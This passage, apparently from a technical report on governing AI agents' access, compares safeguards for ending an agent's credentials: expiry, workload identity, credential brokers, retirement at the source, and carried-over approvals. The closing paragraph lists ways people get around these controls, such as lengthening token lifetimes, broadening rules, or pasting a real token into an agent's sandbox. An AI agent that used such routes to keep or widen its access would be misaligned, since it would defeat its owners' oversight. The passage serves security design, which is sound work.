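The record can provide most of what people want from continuity. The agent can use the notes to resume a three-week upgrade, and a reviewer can see from the history what it has done before. An earlier approval can also carry over, because the record includes what the owner has already agreed to. The exception is work that runs without a break, such as the overnight data transfer.

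Without carried-over approvals, an agent that handles 40 requests a day would need a person to approve 14,600 tokens a year. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It would be better to approve the record once and ask a person only about unusual requests, such as access to a second repository.

This is still partly standing access, since anyone who can start the agent can get it a token, and the agent remains eligible for access even when it has none. A record that nobody maintains is also a risk. But a copied token stops working within hours, each new token is logged, and the server can refuse a request when no run is scheduled. To stop the agent from getting more access, the owner changes one record instead of searching for copies of a secret.

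The record could also lapse unless its owner confirms it from time to time. But if it lapses after 90 days without a run, an agent that prepares quarterly accounts every 91 days will lose its access the day before it is due to start. An interval of 120 days would avoid this.

Most of the evidence for the full pattern consists of designs. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, limit those actions to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

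### How the safeguards compare

The familiar baselines are manual teardown, in which a developer removes the agent's access and machine after each task, and periodic access reviews like those in CyberArk's survey.

| Safeguard | What the developer must do | What happens if nobody acts | What it leaves behind | Evidence that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual teardown | Find and remove everything after each task | Access continues | Whatever the developer missed | Poor: scans find many old credentials still working, and even emergency clean-ups missed some |
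| Periodic review | Justify the access at each review | Access usually continues | Access between tasks until the next review | Poor: 66 per cent of CyberArk's respondents said reviews delay projects |
| Expiry with an imposed maximum | Automate renewal | Access ends | The unused part of the last token's life, and perhaps a renewal program | Good for web certificates since 2015, untested for agents |
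| Workload identity | Write and maintain a rule for each job | The token expires | A rule that lets matching jobs get new tokens | Limited: designs and recent adoption |
| Credential broker | Store the credential and attach it to sessions | The agent loses access when its session ends, but the stored credential remains | The real credential, at the broker and the provider | Limited: available products, but no record of long-term use |
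| Retirement at the source with refusal at each resource | Connect every resource and order the retirement | Access continues until someone orders it | Actions accepted before the refusal began | None on lasting use: only tests of the mechanism |
| Lasting identity with short-lived authority | Keep the record of permitted requests accurate | The token expires, but the agent can request another | The identity record and its permissions | Little: mostly proposals |

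The table covers only access. A team can start the machine from a snapshot prepared before the agent's work and selectively delete the notes kept in memory.

Manual teardown and periodic review are weak because access continues whenever the person responsible is busy or has left the company. Retirement at the source has the same weakness if a person has to order it, but a scheduler could trigger it at the end of every episode. Retirement at the source also covers a gap that expiry leaves, because the overnight merge can go ahead after the agent's token has expired.

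The other safeguards end at least the agent's immediate access if nobody acts, so a developer who needs more time will notice and may look for a way around them. Depending on the safeguard, a team can lengthen a token's lifetime, write a broader rule for its build jobs, add permissions to the identity record, or bypass the broker by pasting the real token into the sandbox. Any of these changes might take a minute and remain in place for years. A company could require a second team's approval for them, as the certificate rules in effect do, but it would have to answer reasonable requests quickly, or developers would learn to avoid the approval step too.
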